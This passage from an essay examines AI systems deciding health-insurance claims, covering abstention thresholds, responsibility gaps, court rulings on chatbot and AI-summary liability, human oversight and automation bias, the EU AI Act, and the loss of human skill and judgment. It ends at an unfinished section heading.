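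The choice of *t* can change which model scores higher. Suppose one model answers 79 questions in a hundred correctly, gets 12 wrong and abstains on 9, while a more cautious model answers 60 correctly, gets 2 wrong and abstains on 38. If *t* is 0.5, a wrong answer loses one point and the first model wins by 67 points to 58. If *t* is 0.75, a wrong answer loses three points and the cautious model wins by 54 to 43. If *t* is 0.9, a wrong answer loses nine points and the cautious model wins by 42 to −29. The ranking changes only because of how much somebody minds a wrong answer, since both models give the same answers each time.

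The people who care most about how confident a model must be before it answers rarely set that threshold, as with the cut-off for refusing claims. A developer whose model often abstains may lose customers to one whose model always answers, and the insurer has to pay staff to deal with abstentions. Kalai and colleagues suggest stating the threshold in the instructions, which would let different users of one model set different thresholds, if the model followed them. The patient would still have no say, because the insurer writes the instructions.

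A high confidence threshold also harms some people. Models are least reliable about facts that appear rarely in their training text, so a cautious model will abstain most often for people with rare diseases. It might tell a patient with a one-in-a-million disorder to ask a specialist, while giving someone with diabetes a full answer about her treatment. The referral is better than an invented guideline if the patient with the rare disorder can get an appointment. If the nearest specialist is four hundred miles away, she might prefer an answer that is 70% likely to be right, provided the system tells her how likely it is.

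The insurer must also decide what happens to a claim when its system returns "I don't know". It could pay the claim, pass it to a doctor or refuse it for lack of evidence. If it refuses such claims, raising *t* would make its letters more accurate but also increase the number of claims it refuses.

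## Whether someone can answer for what an AI system does

Suppose the refusal was wrong, and the patient's illness got worse while she appealed. She may want compensation, but she may also want to know who is to blame. The insurer's managers, the employee who sent the letter and the developers of the model all contributed, and each may have a good excuse.

### How everyone can have an excuse

Most philosophers think people deserve blame for a harm only if they had some control over it and knew, or should have known, that it could happen. In 2004 the philosopher Andreas Matthias argued that sometimes no one meets these conditions when a learning machine causes harm, and he called this a responsibility gap. The programmer of an ordinary machine writes the rules it follows, so a bad rule is the programmer's mistake. But a learning machine derives its rules from data, and neither its programmer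 nor its operator can predict what it will do in every new situation.

Robert Sparrow applied a similar argument to weapons in 2007. In his example, an autonomous aircraft bombs soldiers who have surrendered. Its programmers may have warned the army that it could choose badly, its commander did not pick the target, and punishing the aircraft would be pointless. Sparrow concluded that armies should not use such weapons, because a just war requires someone to be responsible for the deaths it causes.

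The excuses work only for people who took reasonable care. An insurer that never tested its system is to blame in the ordinary way, and so is a developer who hid a known fault. But Baum, Mantel and colleagues (2022), in *From Responsibility to Reason-Giving Explainable Artificial Intelligence*, argue that careful people can cause harm through AI too. A well-tested system may fail when ordinary facts combine in an unusual way. Even a company that buys the best system anyone could build, knowing it will still treat a few people unfairly, seems to have done nothing wrong by using it.

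### Giving a reviewer the system's reasons

Baum and colleagues think that explanations can often close the gap. In their main example, a company uses an AI system to rank job applicants. The system ranks April, a Black woman, low because of her race and gender. Herbert, the hiring manager, rejects her.

They first give two reasons why someone should be responsible. Herbert will probably decide more carefully if other people can blame him for a bad decision. April also has a stronger complaint than someone whose house was destroyed by a storm, because people built and used the system that harmed her. She should be able to demand that one of them admit the wrong and make amends.

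They argue that a person usually has to make the final decision for someone to be answerable for it. If Herbert decides on April's case, she knows to ask him about it. If the system rejected her by itself, people could be responsible only indirectly, for building or buying it. So many people contribute to a large system that it may be impossible to say which of them was at fault, and companies can exploit the confusion.

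To be responsible for something, Herbert must also know that he is doing it. Suppose a woman turns on a light and, through a freak wiring fault, electrocutes a neighbour. She knows that she is turning on a light but not that she is electrocuting anyone. Similarly, Herbert knows that he is rejecting April, but if a trustworthy organisation has certified the system and nothing explains its ranking, he cannot know that he is also discriminating against her. On this account, he is responsible for the rejection but not for the discrimination.

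If an explanation of the ranking showed that April's race had lowered her rank, Herbert could no longer follow it innocently. Even if the explanation listed only her university, hobbies and postcode, he might notice that the university is historically Black and check how the system had ranked similar candidates.

Explanations matter most when Herbert and the system disagree. Suppose he places April among the top three applicants and the system does not. The system may be biased, or it may have detected something he missed, such as that people with her qualifications tend to leave quickly for better jobs. Without an explanation he can't tell which, so his choice between the two judgments is arbitrary. Baum and colleagues conclude that an unexplained recommendation either is pointless, because Herbert would have made the same decision anyway, or deprives him of the knowledge that responsibility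 requires. "Pointless" is a little harsh, since a second opinion that agrees with the first is still worth having.

They want the system to provide its motivating reasons, the ones that actually led to the recommendation, and the weight it gave each. A good justification of the kind Babic and colleagues would accept is not enough for them. Herbert needs the motivating reasons because he is looking for mistakes. With those reasons and their weights, he can find out whether he disagrees with the system about the facts or about how much the facts matter.

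An insurer that followed this advice would need a system that can provide such explanations and a reviewer with time to read them before each refusal goes out. Baum and colleagues allow exceptions when little is at stake or there is no time, as when a self-driving car is about to crash. They also accept that compensation might sometimes make up for having nobody to blame.

### Whether the explanations are good enough

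Existing tools may not provide the understanding this argument depends on. Blame depends on what people could have known when they acted, and they act at different times. A reviewer decides after the system has made its recommendation, so an explanation of that recommendation can reach her in time. A developer acts months earlier and would need to know how the system will treat future patients. An explanation of why it refused one claim may be little help in predicting how it will handle the next. Different people would therefore need different tools, some of which may not exist.

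An unfaithful explanation could even widen the gap. If a system refuses a treatment because of its price but the explanation mentions only clinical facts, a conscientious reviewer has less reason to be suspicious than if she had seen no explanation, and a better excuse afterwards for not questioning the refusal.

Graff (2025), in *Explainable AI Does not Provide Reason Explanations*, objects that AI systems have no motivating reasons to report. Some philosophers think such reasons are states that cause a person's action, or dispose her to act. Graff replies that a motivating reason also involves taking something to count in favour of an action, and that it is unclear how an opaque model's internal states could amount to that. Other philosophers think that explaining someone's reasons means showing what made the action look good to her. This requires her to have recognisable beliefs and concerns,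 which Graff thinks opaque models lack. Graff would describe explanations of AI as causal, and warns that talk of reasons could lead people to rely on the systems too much.

Baum and colleagues anticipated part of this objection. They use "motivating reason" loosely, for information that plays a certain role in producing the output, and do not claim that the system is aware of anything. Their argument about responsibility also seems to hold without the term. Herbert needs to know that April's race lowered her rank, and a causal explanation can establish that.

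A causal explanation can also show what role a fact played, though it is harder to see how. Suppose the patient's record says that an older drug failed, which supports giving her the new one, and that she often missed doses. The missed doses might only cancel that support, because the older drug never had a fair trial. They might also count against her directly, as a sign that she would waste an expensive treatment. A reviewer could accept the first role and reject the second. An engineer can tell the two apart by deleting the failed drug from the record and running the system with and without the note about missed doses. If the note still makes a refusal more likely, it counts against her by itself. So Graff may be right about what reasons are, but the reviewer can still get the information she needs.

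The warning about over-reliance applies more strongly to a language model, because it can write a paragraph of reasons that reads as if a colleague wrote it. Staff could then easily assume that a person had weighed the case.

### Whether a gap would matter

Other philosophers think the search for someone to blame is misguided. In 2022 Peter Königs challenged those who worry about the responsibility gap to specify when it occurs and why it is bad. He was not persuaded by the two main worries, that such gaps have harmful consequences and that they make autonomous weapons incompatible with the rules of war. Huzeyfe Demirtas argued in 2025 that the gap exists but is no reason to avoid AI, and that older technologies raise the same concern.

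Medicine offers some support for this. A patient can die from a side effect that no reasonable trial would have revealed, yet few people conclude that hospitals should stop prescribing drugs. But drug companies have to test their products, report harms and sometimes pay compensation. A gap in blame is easier to accept when duties like these serve some of the same purposes as blame. Anyone who thinks the gap is harmless in insurance should therefore want insurers to have similar duties, and could still blame a developer or insurer who neglected them.

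Kiener, in *AI and Responsibility*, goes further and claims that AI creates too much responsibility rather than too little. He adapts an example from the philosopher Bernard Williams, in which a careful lorry driver kills a child through bad luck. The driver does not deserve blame. But if he said that the death had nothing to do with him, he would insult the child's family. Kiener thinks the driver owes them an answer, which might include an account of what happened, a description of the precautions he took and an apology.

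On Kiener's account, a person must answer for a harm if they caused or helped cause it and had a duty to guard against that kind of harm, even if they did nothing wrong. In one of his examples, an engineer's software speeds up a self-driving car when fog seems to clear, and the car's owner has fitted tyres that save fuel but grip poorly in the wet. The car crashes only because of the combination. The engineer and the owner must both answer for the whole crash. How much each contributed may affect how strong their duty to answer is, but not whether they have one.

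Engineers should build in safeguards, testers should try unusual cases, users should stay within the system's limits, and executives should not let commercial aims override safety. If harm occurs anyway, all of them owe the victim an answer.

Kiener admits that this is impractical. The patient cannot question two hundred people, and picking one of them would be arbitrary. He suggests that somebody could volunteer, which would make it fair to hold that person answerable. The insurer could name a manager who agrees in advance to answer for every refusal, although she might take the blame for faults she had no power to prevent.

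He has shown that people can owe an answer when nobody is to blame, but not that somebody is always to blame. He recognises this, and doubts that people would still need someone to blame if there were a good system of answering, unless the answers revealed a fault. That seems too optimistic. The lorry driver's apology means something partly because the driver was there. An engineer who had never heard of the patient, and can say only that the tests went well, gives her very little. If she suspects that the insurer saved money by refusing her, she will want someone to find out whether that is true.

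### When errors become rare

Better engineering strengthens the excuses for errors, even though fewer errors leave fewer people looking for someone to blame. Suppose the insurer decides a million requests a year, using either a system that gets 10% of them wrong or one that gets 0.1% wrong. Suppose also that the errors are independent, that half are wrongful refusals, and that a wrongful refusal does $20,000 of harm on average.

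| | 10% error | 0.1% error |
|---|---|---|
| Expected errors in a year | 100,000 | 1,000 |
| Range that would contain the total in about 95% of years | 99,400 to 100,600 | 940 to 1,060 |
| Chance that a particular decision is wrong | 1 in 10 | 1 in 1,000 |
| Cost of compensating every wrongly refused patient | $1 billion | $10 million |
| The same cost, spread over all requests | $1,000 each | $10 each |

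The insurer can predict the yearly total quite accurately for either system, so its managers cannot claim they had no idea anyone would be harmed. But with the better system, they have hardly any reason to suspect a particular letter.

Whether managers who know a system's error rate are to blame for its mistakes depends on what else they could have done. Suppose the insurer's own staff would get 2% of the requests wrong. The system with a 10% error rate then makes 80,000 more mistakes than the staff would, and managers who installed it to save money are to blame for that choice. The system with a 0.1% error rate makes 19,000 fewer mistakes than the staff would. A patient it wrongly refuses is still harmed, but it is hard to say what the managers should have done differently, unless they ignored an affordable way to reduce its errors further or made appeals needlessly slow.

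Vaccination is a close comparison. Health authorities know that a vaccine given to millions of people will seriously injure a few, but cannot know which ones. People seldom blame the nurse or the authority if the vaccine was worth giving. Many countries still compensate those it injures, without requiring proof that anyone was at fault, because they were harmed by a programme that benefited everybody else.

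The same reasoning supports a duty to compensate patients. As errors become rarer, it gets harder to blame anyone for them but cheaper to compensate the victims. At $10 a request, the insurer could hardly claim that the cost would ruin it. Paying for every error would also give the insurer a reason to prevent errors, which is one of the purposes Baum and colleagues assign to blame.

Compensation depends on somebody finding the errors. An insurer saves money whenever a wrongly refused patient gives up, so it should not be the only one looking. If auditors check 2,000 decisions at random, they will find about 200 mistakes with the worse system and about two with the better one, which is too few to show a pattern.

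The mistakes may well follow a pattern, because real errors are seldom independent. The thousand mistakes might include almost every patient with one rare disease. The system would then be unreliable for those patients, and someone who compared results by diagnosis could foresee which claims it would get wrong. Managers who never looked would have a poor excuse, and no excuse if they had received three complaints about the same disease. They therefore have a duty to investigate even when the system's average accuracy is impressive.

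Reliability also affects what the insurer can fairly expect of a reviewer. Suppose she gets 2% of cases wrong when she works alone, and her mistakes are unrelated to the system's. If she disagrees with the system that is wrong 10% of the time, she has about an 84% chance of being right, so she should normally overrule it. If she disagrees with the system that is wrong 0.1% of the time, the system has about a 95% chance of being right. If she therefore defers to it, she will approve a wrong decision in about one disagreement in twenty, and it would be unfair to blame her for that.

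Baum and colleagues concede that a track record like this can make her choice less arbitrary. She still can't tell from it whether this is the one case in twenty. An explanation might help her tell, for instance if it included the claim that the record contained no earlier treatment when she had just read about one on page 12. She would then know that the system was wrong, and would be to blame if she signed anyway. So if someone is to answer for what the system does, a very reliable system needs explanations at least as much as a poor one.

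### What courts have decided

Courts usually face an easier question, because they can hold a company liable without finding an individual who deserves blame. In *Moffatt v. Air Canada*, which a British Columbia tribunal decided in February 2024, a man had asked the airline's chatbot about reduced fares after his grandmother died. The chatbot wrongly told him that he could apply for the reduction after travelling, and the airline refused to pay. It argued in effect that the chatbot was "a separate legal entity" responsible for its own actions.

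The tribunal rejected this and ordered the airline to compensate him. It held that a company is responsible for all the information on its website, whether a chatbot or an ordinary page provides it, and that the airline had not taken reasonable care to make the chatbot accurate. The airline also pointed out that the correct rule was elsewhere on its site, but the tribunal saw no reason why a customer should have to check one part of the site against another.

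That was a small claim, and the decision does not bind other courts. A German ruling of May 2026 concerns a larger system. Two Munich publishers complained about Google's AI Overviews, the summaries that appear above its search results. When someone searched for one publisher's name with the German word for "scam", the summary described the publisher as known for dubious practices and linked it to businesses it had no connection to. The source it cited did not mention either publisher.

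Munich Regional Court I (2026) treated an AI-generated summary as Google's own statement because it had its own wording and structure and made claims that none of the linked pages contained. The court rejected Google's arguments that it was only displaying information from other people's websites and that users knew to check AI-generated text against the links. The judges noted that Google could have compared the summary with its sources. They also held that a false statement doesn't become acceptable just because readers could disprove it with further research, and observed that the summaries would be much less useful if people had to check every link.

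The publishers could not sue the websites, because the websites had never made the false claim. The court worried that if Google were liable only for obvious violations that someone had reported, as it is for ordinary search results, victims of less obvious falsehoods might have no remedy. It therefore ordered Google to stop making most of the disputed claims, with a fine of up to €250,000 for each breach of the order.

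The order is interim, and Google was preparing to appeal in June, according to *Google pushes back against major Munich court ruling* (So, 2026). It also does not settle whether Google was at fault, since German courts can order someone to stop spreading a falsehood without finding them at fault. In November 2025, another chamber of the same court had already held OpenAI liable, also at first instance, for output that infringed copyright, although users had written the prompts, according to lecture slides on the case (Förster, 2026).

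Four days after the ruling on Google, a court in Berlin reached a different result in a trade mark case. A perfume company wanted to stop a search engine's AI answers from naming cheap imitations of its products. LG Berlin II (2026) refused, because EU law prohibits a company's use of a trade mark only if the company actively controls that use and makes it part of its own commercial communication. The court found that the search engine's operator did neither, because the operator did not steer the content of the AI text and merely provided the technology that presented other people's content.

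Both decisions can be right, because they apply different laws. But the judges described control very differently. The Munich court considered it enough that Google alone could influence the algorithms, while the Berlin court held that the operator's control over the technology did not amount to control over the text. Matthias's argument depends on the same distinction, since a company can control how its system works in general without controlling what it produces in a particular case. For liability, the Munich approach has a practical advantage, because the company that runs a system is better able than its victims to reduce errors and pay for those that remain.

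Under that approach, the insurer could not escape liability for the invented guideline by telling patients to check its letters. It is less certain whether the law would make the insurer pay for a careful but mistaken refusal. Air Canada lost partly because it had been careless, and the Munich court did not award damages.

### Making the system answer for itself

Some people have proposed giving advanced AI systems legal personhood so that victims could sue them. In 2017 the European Parliament asked the European Commission to consider a special legal status for the most sophisticated autonomous robots, partly so that the robots would have to pay for damage. Pope Leo XIV has warned that legal personhood for AI risks obscuring human responsibility.

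The warning is open to doubt because the law already treats companies as persons, which often helps victims. The patient can sue the insurer without working out which of its employees made the mistake. But a company can own money and has directors whom a court can question, whereas an AI system would have only the money that someone gave it.

Air Canada's argument in *Moffatt* failed because the chatbot was part of its website. If the law had treated the chatbot as a person, the airline would have had a better case for telling its customer to seek compensation from the chatbot instead. An insurer could then set up its claims system as a separate legal person with little money, and patients who sued would have to share whatever it had.

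Lawmakers could prevent this by requiring the system to carry enough insurance, or by keeping the company liable as well. But they can already require companies to insure against the harm their systems do, without making the systems persons. If a future AI system were a moral agent, as Semler thinks possible, there might be better grounds for holding it responsible. Even then, the people who chose to use it on patients would have to answer for that choice.

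## Whether a person with the last word makes decisions better

Organisations that use AI on patients often promise human oversight, meaning that a person reads the system's outputs and can overrule them. This is the usual answer to concerns that better engineering does not resolve. The insurer could adopt it immediately by having an employee approve every refusal before it goes out. Susienka thinks patients may be owed a human decision even if it is no more accurate, but most people who ask for oversight also expect it to catch mistakes, and that expectation can be tested.

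### What an overseer adds

Buijsman thinks that even someone who cares only about outcomes must consider more than a system's accuracy, which defenders of reliable but opaque systems tend to focus on. In high-stakes work such as medicine, a person usually reads the system's output and then decides. What happens to the patient depends on both the output and the decision, but the developers have measured only the output. Outcomes also depend on how well an organisation later corrects the system's mistakes, which is harder if nobody can tell why it made them.

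Suppose a system is right 95% of the time. Its overseer catches 30% of its errors and wrongly overrules 4% of its correct outputs. Every decision is either to pay or to refuse, so overruling an error always puts it right. The share of correct final decisions is

0.95 × 0.96 + 0.05 × 0.30 = 0.912 + 0.015 = 0.927

or 92.7%, which is worse than the system alone. In 1,000 decisions the overseer corrects 15 errors and spoils 38 correct outputs. The table shows what happens if she behaves the same way with other systems.

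| System alone | Errors corrected per 1,000 | Correct outputs spoiled per 1,000 | System and overseer together |
|---|---|---|---|
| 80% | 60 | 32 | 82.8% |
| 90% | 30 | 36 | 89.4% |
| 95% | 15 | 38 | 92.7% |
| 99% | 3 | 40 | 95.3% |

The overseer improves on the worst system, makes no net difference at an accuracy of about 88%, and does more harm as accuracy rises above that. She lowers accuracy by 2.3 percentage points with the 95% system and by 3.7 with the 99% one. To improve on the 99% system, an overseer who catches 30% of the errors would have to wrongly overrule fewer than about three correct outputs in a thousand.

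*Measuring the Human Contribution When AI Is Allowed* (2026), a paper on testing how well people work with AI, requires measuring both how often someone catches errors and how often they leave correct output alone. An insurer that reported only how many errors its reviewers caught could be hiding a larger number of correct outputs that they changed.

These rates are invented, and a real overseer would probably behave differently with a better system.

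### Ignoring good advice and following bad

Schemmer, Kuehl and colleagues (2023), in *Appropriate Reliance on AI Advice*, had about 200 people judge whether hotel reviews were genuine or fake. For each of 16 reviews, participants gave an answer, saw an AI's answer and could then change their own. They earned 12 cents for each correct decision. Among those who saw the AI's answers without explanations, accuracy went from 55.5% to 53.9%, a difference that could be chance. They kept their answer 72% of the time when they had been right and the AI was wrong, but switched only 30% of the time when they had been wrong and the AI was right.

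In the experiment by Schemmer and colleagues, people struggled to tell good advice from bad. The system was 86% accurate overall, but the researchers chose the reviews so that half its advice was wrong, and anyone who always followed it would have scored 50%. Buijsman cites the experiment as a case where a system with 86% accuracy did not help, but the participants were not given advice that accurate.

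Telling people how accurate a system is may not help much. In a 2019 experiment that Buijsman describes, people told that a model was 95% accurate agreed with it 81% of the time, while those told it was 60% accurate still agreed 75% of the time.

People can also trust AI too much. In 2024 Klingbeil, Grützner and Schreck studied risky financial choices in a game. Just knowing that advice came from an AI led people to follow it even when it contradicted the available information and their own assessment, sometimes at other people's expense.

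Dell'Acqua (2022) argues in *Falling Asleep at the Wheel* that people have less reason to make an effort as their AI improves. To test this, he hired 181 professional recruiters to review 44 job applications each and judge the applicants' mathematical ability, which was not obvious from the applications (Collins, 2024, *Human-AI collaboration*). According to Buijsman, recruiters with an 85% accurate AI did worse overall than those with a 75% accurate one, and spent less time on the task. Experienced recruiters were more likely to think for themselves, which improved their results with the weaker AI and worsened them with the better one, roughly as expected from the table.

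Newer studies find the same two kinds of mistake. In *AI Knows Best?* (2025), people made decisions about tutoring with an AI that was right 80% of the time, and in most conditions they did worse than the AI alone. Novices trusted the AI more than experts did, which made them more accurate overall but also led them to accept more of its errors. *Toward Human-AI Complementarity Across Diverse Tasks* (2026) looked at 122 questions on which an AI had low confidence, where a person's judgment should matter most. Showing people the AI's top two answers raised their accuracy by 17.4 percentage points when the AI was right. When it was wrong, the gain was 5.3 points, which could be due to chance.

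Researchers disagree about whether people more often rely on AI too much or too little. Vasconcelos, Jörke and colleagues (2022) say in *Explanations Can Reduce Overreliance on AI Systems During Decision-Making* that most studies find over-reliance, while *AI, Take the Wheel* (2026) cites a 2025 review that found under-reliance more often. An insurer would need to know which mistake its own staff tend to make, because a warning to be more sceptical helps with over-reliance but makes under-reliance worse.

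### When an explanation helps someone check

An AI system's explanations often make it more persuasive without helping an overseer tell good outputs from bad. *Hallucinations in Organization-backed AI advisors* (2026) describes an experiment in which a language model's explanations made people rely more on its answers, whether right or wrong. People relied less on wrong answers when the model cited sources.

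Vasconcelos and colleagues suspected that many explanations fail because checking them takes as much effort as doing the task. They ran five studies with 731 people, who had to work out which of four exits led out of a maze. A simulated AI suggested an exit and was right 80% of the time. Some people also saw its route highlighted on the maze, and when the AI was wrong, the route went through a wall.

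The highlighted route reduced over-reliance in the largest maze, a grid of 50 by 50 squares, but made no clear difference in small and medium mazes. Written directions ("left, up, right") were no better than no explanation. When the route turned blue after crossing a wall, nobody accepted a wrong answer, though only 15 people saw this version. In another of the studies, raising the bonus for a correct answer from one cent to 50 cents also reduced over-reliance.

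People therefore seem to check more when checking is easier or better rewarded. An insurer could make it easier by having its system link each statement in a refusal to the relevant page of the medical record, and by giving reviewers time to look.

A maze is an unusually favourable case, though. A route that reaches an exit without crossing a wall proves that the exit is right, even if the AI found it by luck, so the explanation can be useful without showing how the AI worked. A refusal rarely comes with such proof. The reviewer can confirm that the system described page 7 accurately, but she has to read the other 39 pages to find out whether they contain evidence against the refusal.

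Explanations may also keep people alert. In a 2024 experiment by Nicolas Spatola, which Buijsman summarises, people solved reasoning puzzles with a chatbot that gave either answers alone or answers with explanations. Those who saw only answers relied on it more, and continued to rely on it just as much after it began making more mistakes. The more they had relied on it while it was accurate, the worse they did overall.

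Leaving out part of the explanation can also help. De Jong, Paananen and colleagues (2025), in *Cognitive Forcing for Better Decision-Making*, asked 264 people to find the shortest path through a network and 210 to correct short texts. Partial explanations, which left people to do some of the thinking, reduced over-reliance on incorrect suggestions.

Reducing over-reliance is not enough, because an overseer must still rely on the AI when it is right. *Hallucinations in Organization-backed AI advisors* also reports a test of three other remedies with 400 people: a permanent disclaimer, highlighting of uncertain words, and advice that implied the answer without stating it. Each reduced over-reliance in at least some conditions, but they generally did not make people better at relying on the AI when it was right and rejecting it when it was wrong. Some participants became more confident after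 relying on it badly.

*When Thinking Pays Off* (2025), an experiment with 180 people, found that incentives reduced over-reliance on AI and improved joint performance, but fixed incentives also led people to pursue the reward at the expense of good decisions. If an insurer paid reviewers for each refusal they overturned, they would probably overturn many, including correct ones.

### Taking the blame without the control

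The phrase "moral crumple zone" in Yeung's warning about reviewers comes from the anthropologist Madeleine Clare Elish. A car's crumple zone collapses in a crash to protect the people inside. Elish argues that a person nominally in charge of an automated system can similarly protect the company behind it by taking the blame.

The overseer of the 99% accurate system is in this position. In 1,000 decisions the system makes ten errors, and she approves and signs seven of them. The insurer can truthfully say that she was free to overrule them. But other people decided how many files she gets each hour and what the system shows her. Her manager may also have noticed the 40 correct decisions she overruled and told her to interfere less. If she complies, she will probably catch fewer errors too.

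A responsibility gap exists when there is nobody to blame for an error. An organisation that appoints a reviewer supplies somebody to blame, which can appear to close the gap without protecting the patient any better. It would be fair to blame the reviewer for an error that she had the time, information and authority to catch. If a careful person in her job would usually have missed the error too, the people who designed the job deserve more of the blame.

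### What European law requires

Article 14 of the EU's AI Act requires developers to design high-risk systems so that people can effectively oversee them. Under the amended text in the European Commission's *Article 14*, the people in charge must be able to understand the system's limits, interpret its output, disregard or reverse that output, stop the system safely, and stay aware of "automation bias", the Act's term for a tendency to over-rely on the system. For systems that identify people remotely from features such as their faces, at least two competent people must separately confirm a match before anyone acts on it, with possible exceptions for police and border authorities.

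These rules were due to apply from August 2026, but the delay that the Commission proposed in 2025 is now law. The European Union's *Regulation (EU) 2026/1744* (2026), adopted on 8 July, attributes the delay partly to late technical standards. artificialintelligenceact.eu's *Article 14* gives the new dates: 2 December 2027 for the Act's list of high-risk uses, which includes some uses in hiring and education, and 2 August 2028 for AI in products that already have their own safety rules. Only one of the standards, on quality management, had appeared by October 2026, according to European Parliament Research's timeline *AI Act* (2025, since updated).

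The law puts much of the duty on the company that provides the system. *Automation bias in the AI Act* argues that this does not adequately address the design and context that cause people to over-rely on AI. If the insurer buys its system, the developer can warn reviewers about automation bias, but the insurer sets their workload.

Awareness may not achieve much anyway. In a 2023 study that Buijsman describes, 758 management consultants worked on several tasks, some of them with GPT-4. On a business problem that the model handled badly, consultants who used it did 23% worse than those who worked alone. A short training session on using the model worsened their results, with a drop of 29% for those who attended it and 16% for those who didn't. This is discouraging for a rule that depends on people's awareness, although learning to use a tool isn't the same as learning about its errors.

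Regulators will also have to decide what counts as effective oversight. *How to Test for Compliance with Human Oversight Requirements in AI Regulation?* (2025) describes methods ranging from simple checklists to expensive experiments. A checklist can confirm that a system has a stop button, but testing whether a reviewer improves decisions would require giving her a mix of known errors and correct outputs and counting how many of each she accepts or overrides.

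### The case for keeping the overseer

Counting mistakes treats them all as equally bad. With the 99% accurate system, the overseer spoils about 13 correct decisions for each error she catches. She is still worth having if the errors she catches do, on average, more than 13 times as much harm as the ones she introduces. If she reviews only refusals, and 99% of those are correct, she causes about 13 needless payments for each wrongful refusal she catches. Patients would probably accept that exchange more readily than the insurer would.

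This defence requires the person with the last word to catch severe errors. She may well do so when the error is absurd. A doctor would see within seconds that the system was wrong to refuse insulin to someone with type 1 diabetes, even if she were less accurate than the system on ordinary claims. But a severe error can also look ordinary, and most of these experiments don't separate severe errors from minor ones.

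Human oversight can also increase the number of correct decisions. A court may grant a default judgment when a defendant does not respond to a lawsuit, but someone still has to check that the claim meets the legal requirements. In *AI Assistance for Human Review of Default Judgments* (2026), an AI assistant alone was more accurate than unassisted people on every requirement, and people using the assistant were generally more accurate still. They sometimes followed its mistakes, but they gained more from its correct advice.

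That result is better than past research would suggest. *Human-AI Complementarity* (2025) cites a 2024 review by Vaccaro and colleagues, which found that people and AI together often do worse than one of them would alone. Gains were more likely when people were better than the AI at the task or when the AI did only part of the work. The court reviewers were worse than their assistant, but it may have helped that they could check one requirement at a time.

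A person with the power to change a decision also keeps it open to challenge. Even a patient with a full explanation of the decision needs someone who can act on her objections. Buijsman adds that such challenges improve a system over time, because they show its mistakes to people who can fix them.

Appeals also direct the overseer's attention to cases where the system is more likely to be wrong. Patients with good claims have more reason to appeal, so a system that is correct in 99% of all refusals might be correct in only 80% of those that patients appeal. At 80% accuracy, the overseer in the table improves the results. This is a reason to have people review appeals instead of signing every letter. Patients who are too ill to appeal would benefit less from this arrangement, and some might get worse while they waited.

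### Giving the machine a different job

Buijsman would address these problems by changing the AI's role rather than by finding better overseers. He would avoid systems whose output is more or less the final decision, because they leave the person little to do except agree or disagree. He therefore prefers to have AI assist a person who can state her own reasons.

One of his examples is a system for sepsis that suggests possible diagnoses and the tests that would help decide between them. The doctor bases her diagnosis on the test results, so she can explain it in familiar medical terms. But she may not be able to explain why the system never suggested some other disease, so it still has some influence on her diagnosis.

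In a Swedish study of breast cancer screening, one radiologist and an AI system read each scan independently, in place of the usual two radiologists. If either suspected cancer, the patient had further tests. This saved work and detected more cancers. To see why independence helps, suppose each reader finds 80 of 100 cancers and their misses are unrelated. Together they miss only four. But if each also wrongly flags 5% of healthy patients, together they flag almost 10%, so the arrangement suits cases where a false alarm does much less harm than a missed illness. *Beyond AI advice* (2026) also finds that combining independent judgments from people and AI improves accuracy.

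Buijsman's third example is a health insurer. Its system automatically pays claims that score above a threshold, and staff regularly check a selection of these. Every other claim goes to an employee, who is told that the case is complicated and decides without AI. Employees pay many of these claims. Anyone whose claim is refused can therefore speak to a person who considered it and can give reasons. That would meet much of Susienka's objection and give the patient specific reasons to contest.

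The employee might still wrongly refuse more valid claims than the system would have. Buijsman accepts that if an opaque system produces better results once people are using it, outcomes give no reason to reject it. The case for letting the employee decide would then depend on what patients are owed.

She may not be fully independent of the system either. She knows that a claim reached her because the system did not approve it, and if most of those claims deserve refusal, she may start to expect that each one does. The insurer could counter this by sending her some claims that the system would have approved, without telling her which. The insurer would also learn how often she refuses such claims.

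## Whether people keep their skill and judgment as AI becomes more reliable

In Buijsman's version of the insurer, an employee decides the difficult claims without help from AI. This works only if she can judge claims by herself. She probably learned to do that on thousands of ordinary claims, which the system now pays automatically, so her successor will have to learn some other way. Some philosophers think AI becomes more dangerous in this way as it gets better, because people who can rely on it have less reason to practise, to understand what is going on or to make up their own minds.

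### Why success could be the danger

A reviewer who spends ten minutes on each file gets through about 10,000 files a year. If the system is wrong about 10% of them, she sees roughly 1,000 errors and has plenty of chances to learn to spot them. If it is wrong about 0.1%, she sees about ten. Even if she started out good at spotting errors, she will struggle to stay good at something she does less than once a month, and better engineering would give her even less practice.

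The philosopher John Danaher examines rule by algorithm in *The Threat of Algocracy* (2016). He argues that public decisions are legitimate only if the people subject to them can take part in the process and understand it, however good the results. If an algorithm set welfare payments better than any official could, citizens would have to give up the better results or accept a process in which they had no real part. Danaher doubts that either resisting such systems or adapting to them would work without sacrificing other things people value in public life.

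Danaher later extended the worry beyond government. As Berber (2023) explains in *Automated decision-making and the problem of evil*, he fears that people will stop being moral agents, who make decisions, and become moral patients, for whom others decide. Someone who approves a machine's recommendation without weighing the arguments is only "rubber-stamping" it. Berber adds that many people might be glad to rubber-stamp, since moral decisions are stressful and mistakes bring guilt or punishment. The result could be moral complacency, in which people stop asking moral questions because a reliable system seems to have answered them. An employee who has signed 5,000 correct refusals may no longer wonder whether the policy should exclude those treatments.

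According to *Against Moral Deference*, the philosophers Cheng-hung Tsai and Hsiu-lin Ku imagine that engineers have perfected every technical aspect of AI, including opacity, privacy and hallucination, and ask what concerns would remain. Eisikovits and Feldman, who asked a similar question about bias, think people would lose practical wisdom, the ability to judge what a situation requires. They rely on Aristotle, who thought that reasoning well is the distinctive human activity, that people become virtuous by doing it, and that it is part of a good life as well as a means to one. If he was right, people lose something valuable when a machine takes over hiring or lending, even if it makes every decision better than they would. This argument also covers everyday decisions, whereas Susienka's worry about the decision-maker's dignity concerns grave ones.

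The argument that people will lose practical wisdom as AI becomes more reliable depends on AI taking over a large part of life. Most people have never decided an insurance claim or sat on a hiring panel, and they can learn practical wisdom from raising children or looking after a friend. The argument is more worrying if people also ask AI how to do those things.

*Against Moral Deference* replies that people will hand over few moral decisions to AI, because they cannot hand over the responsibility. The paper reads Aristotle as saying that responsibility requires both control and knowledge. It argues that a sophisticated AI might have the control but would lack the knowledge, because people recognise what matters morally partly through fear, shame and pity, which an AI would not feel. Since an AI could not be responsible for a decision, people would have a reason to stay involved.

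That is why people should stay involved, but they might not. Even though the insurer's reviewer is responsible for every letter she signs, she has good reason to defer to a system that is almost always right.

Berber thinks humanity may have to choose between a world with less harm and one in which people remain moral agents. She doubts the choice is all or nothing, but says nobody yet has a principled way to make it. It would help to know how much skill and judgment people lose.

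### Doctors with the AI switched off

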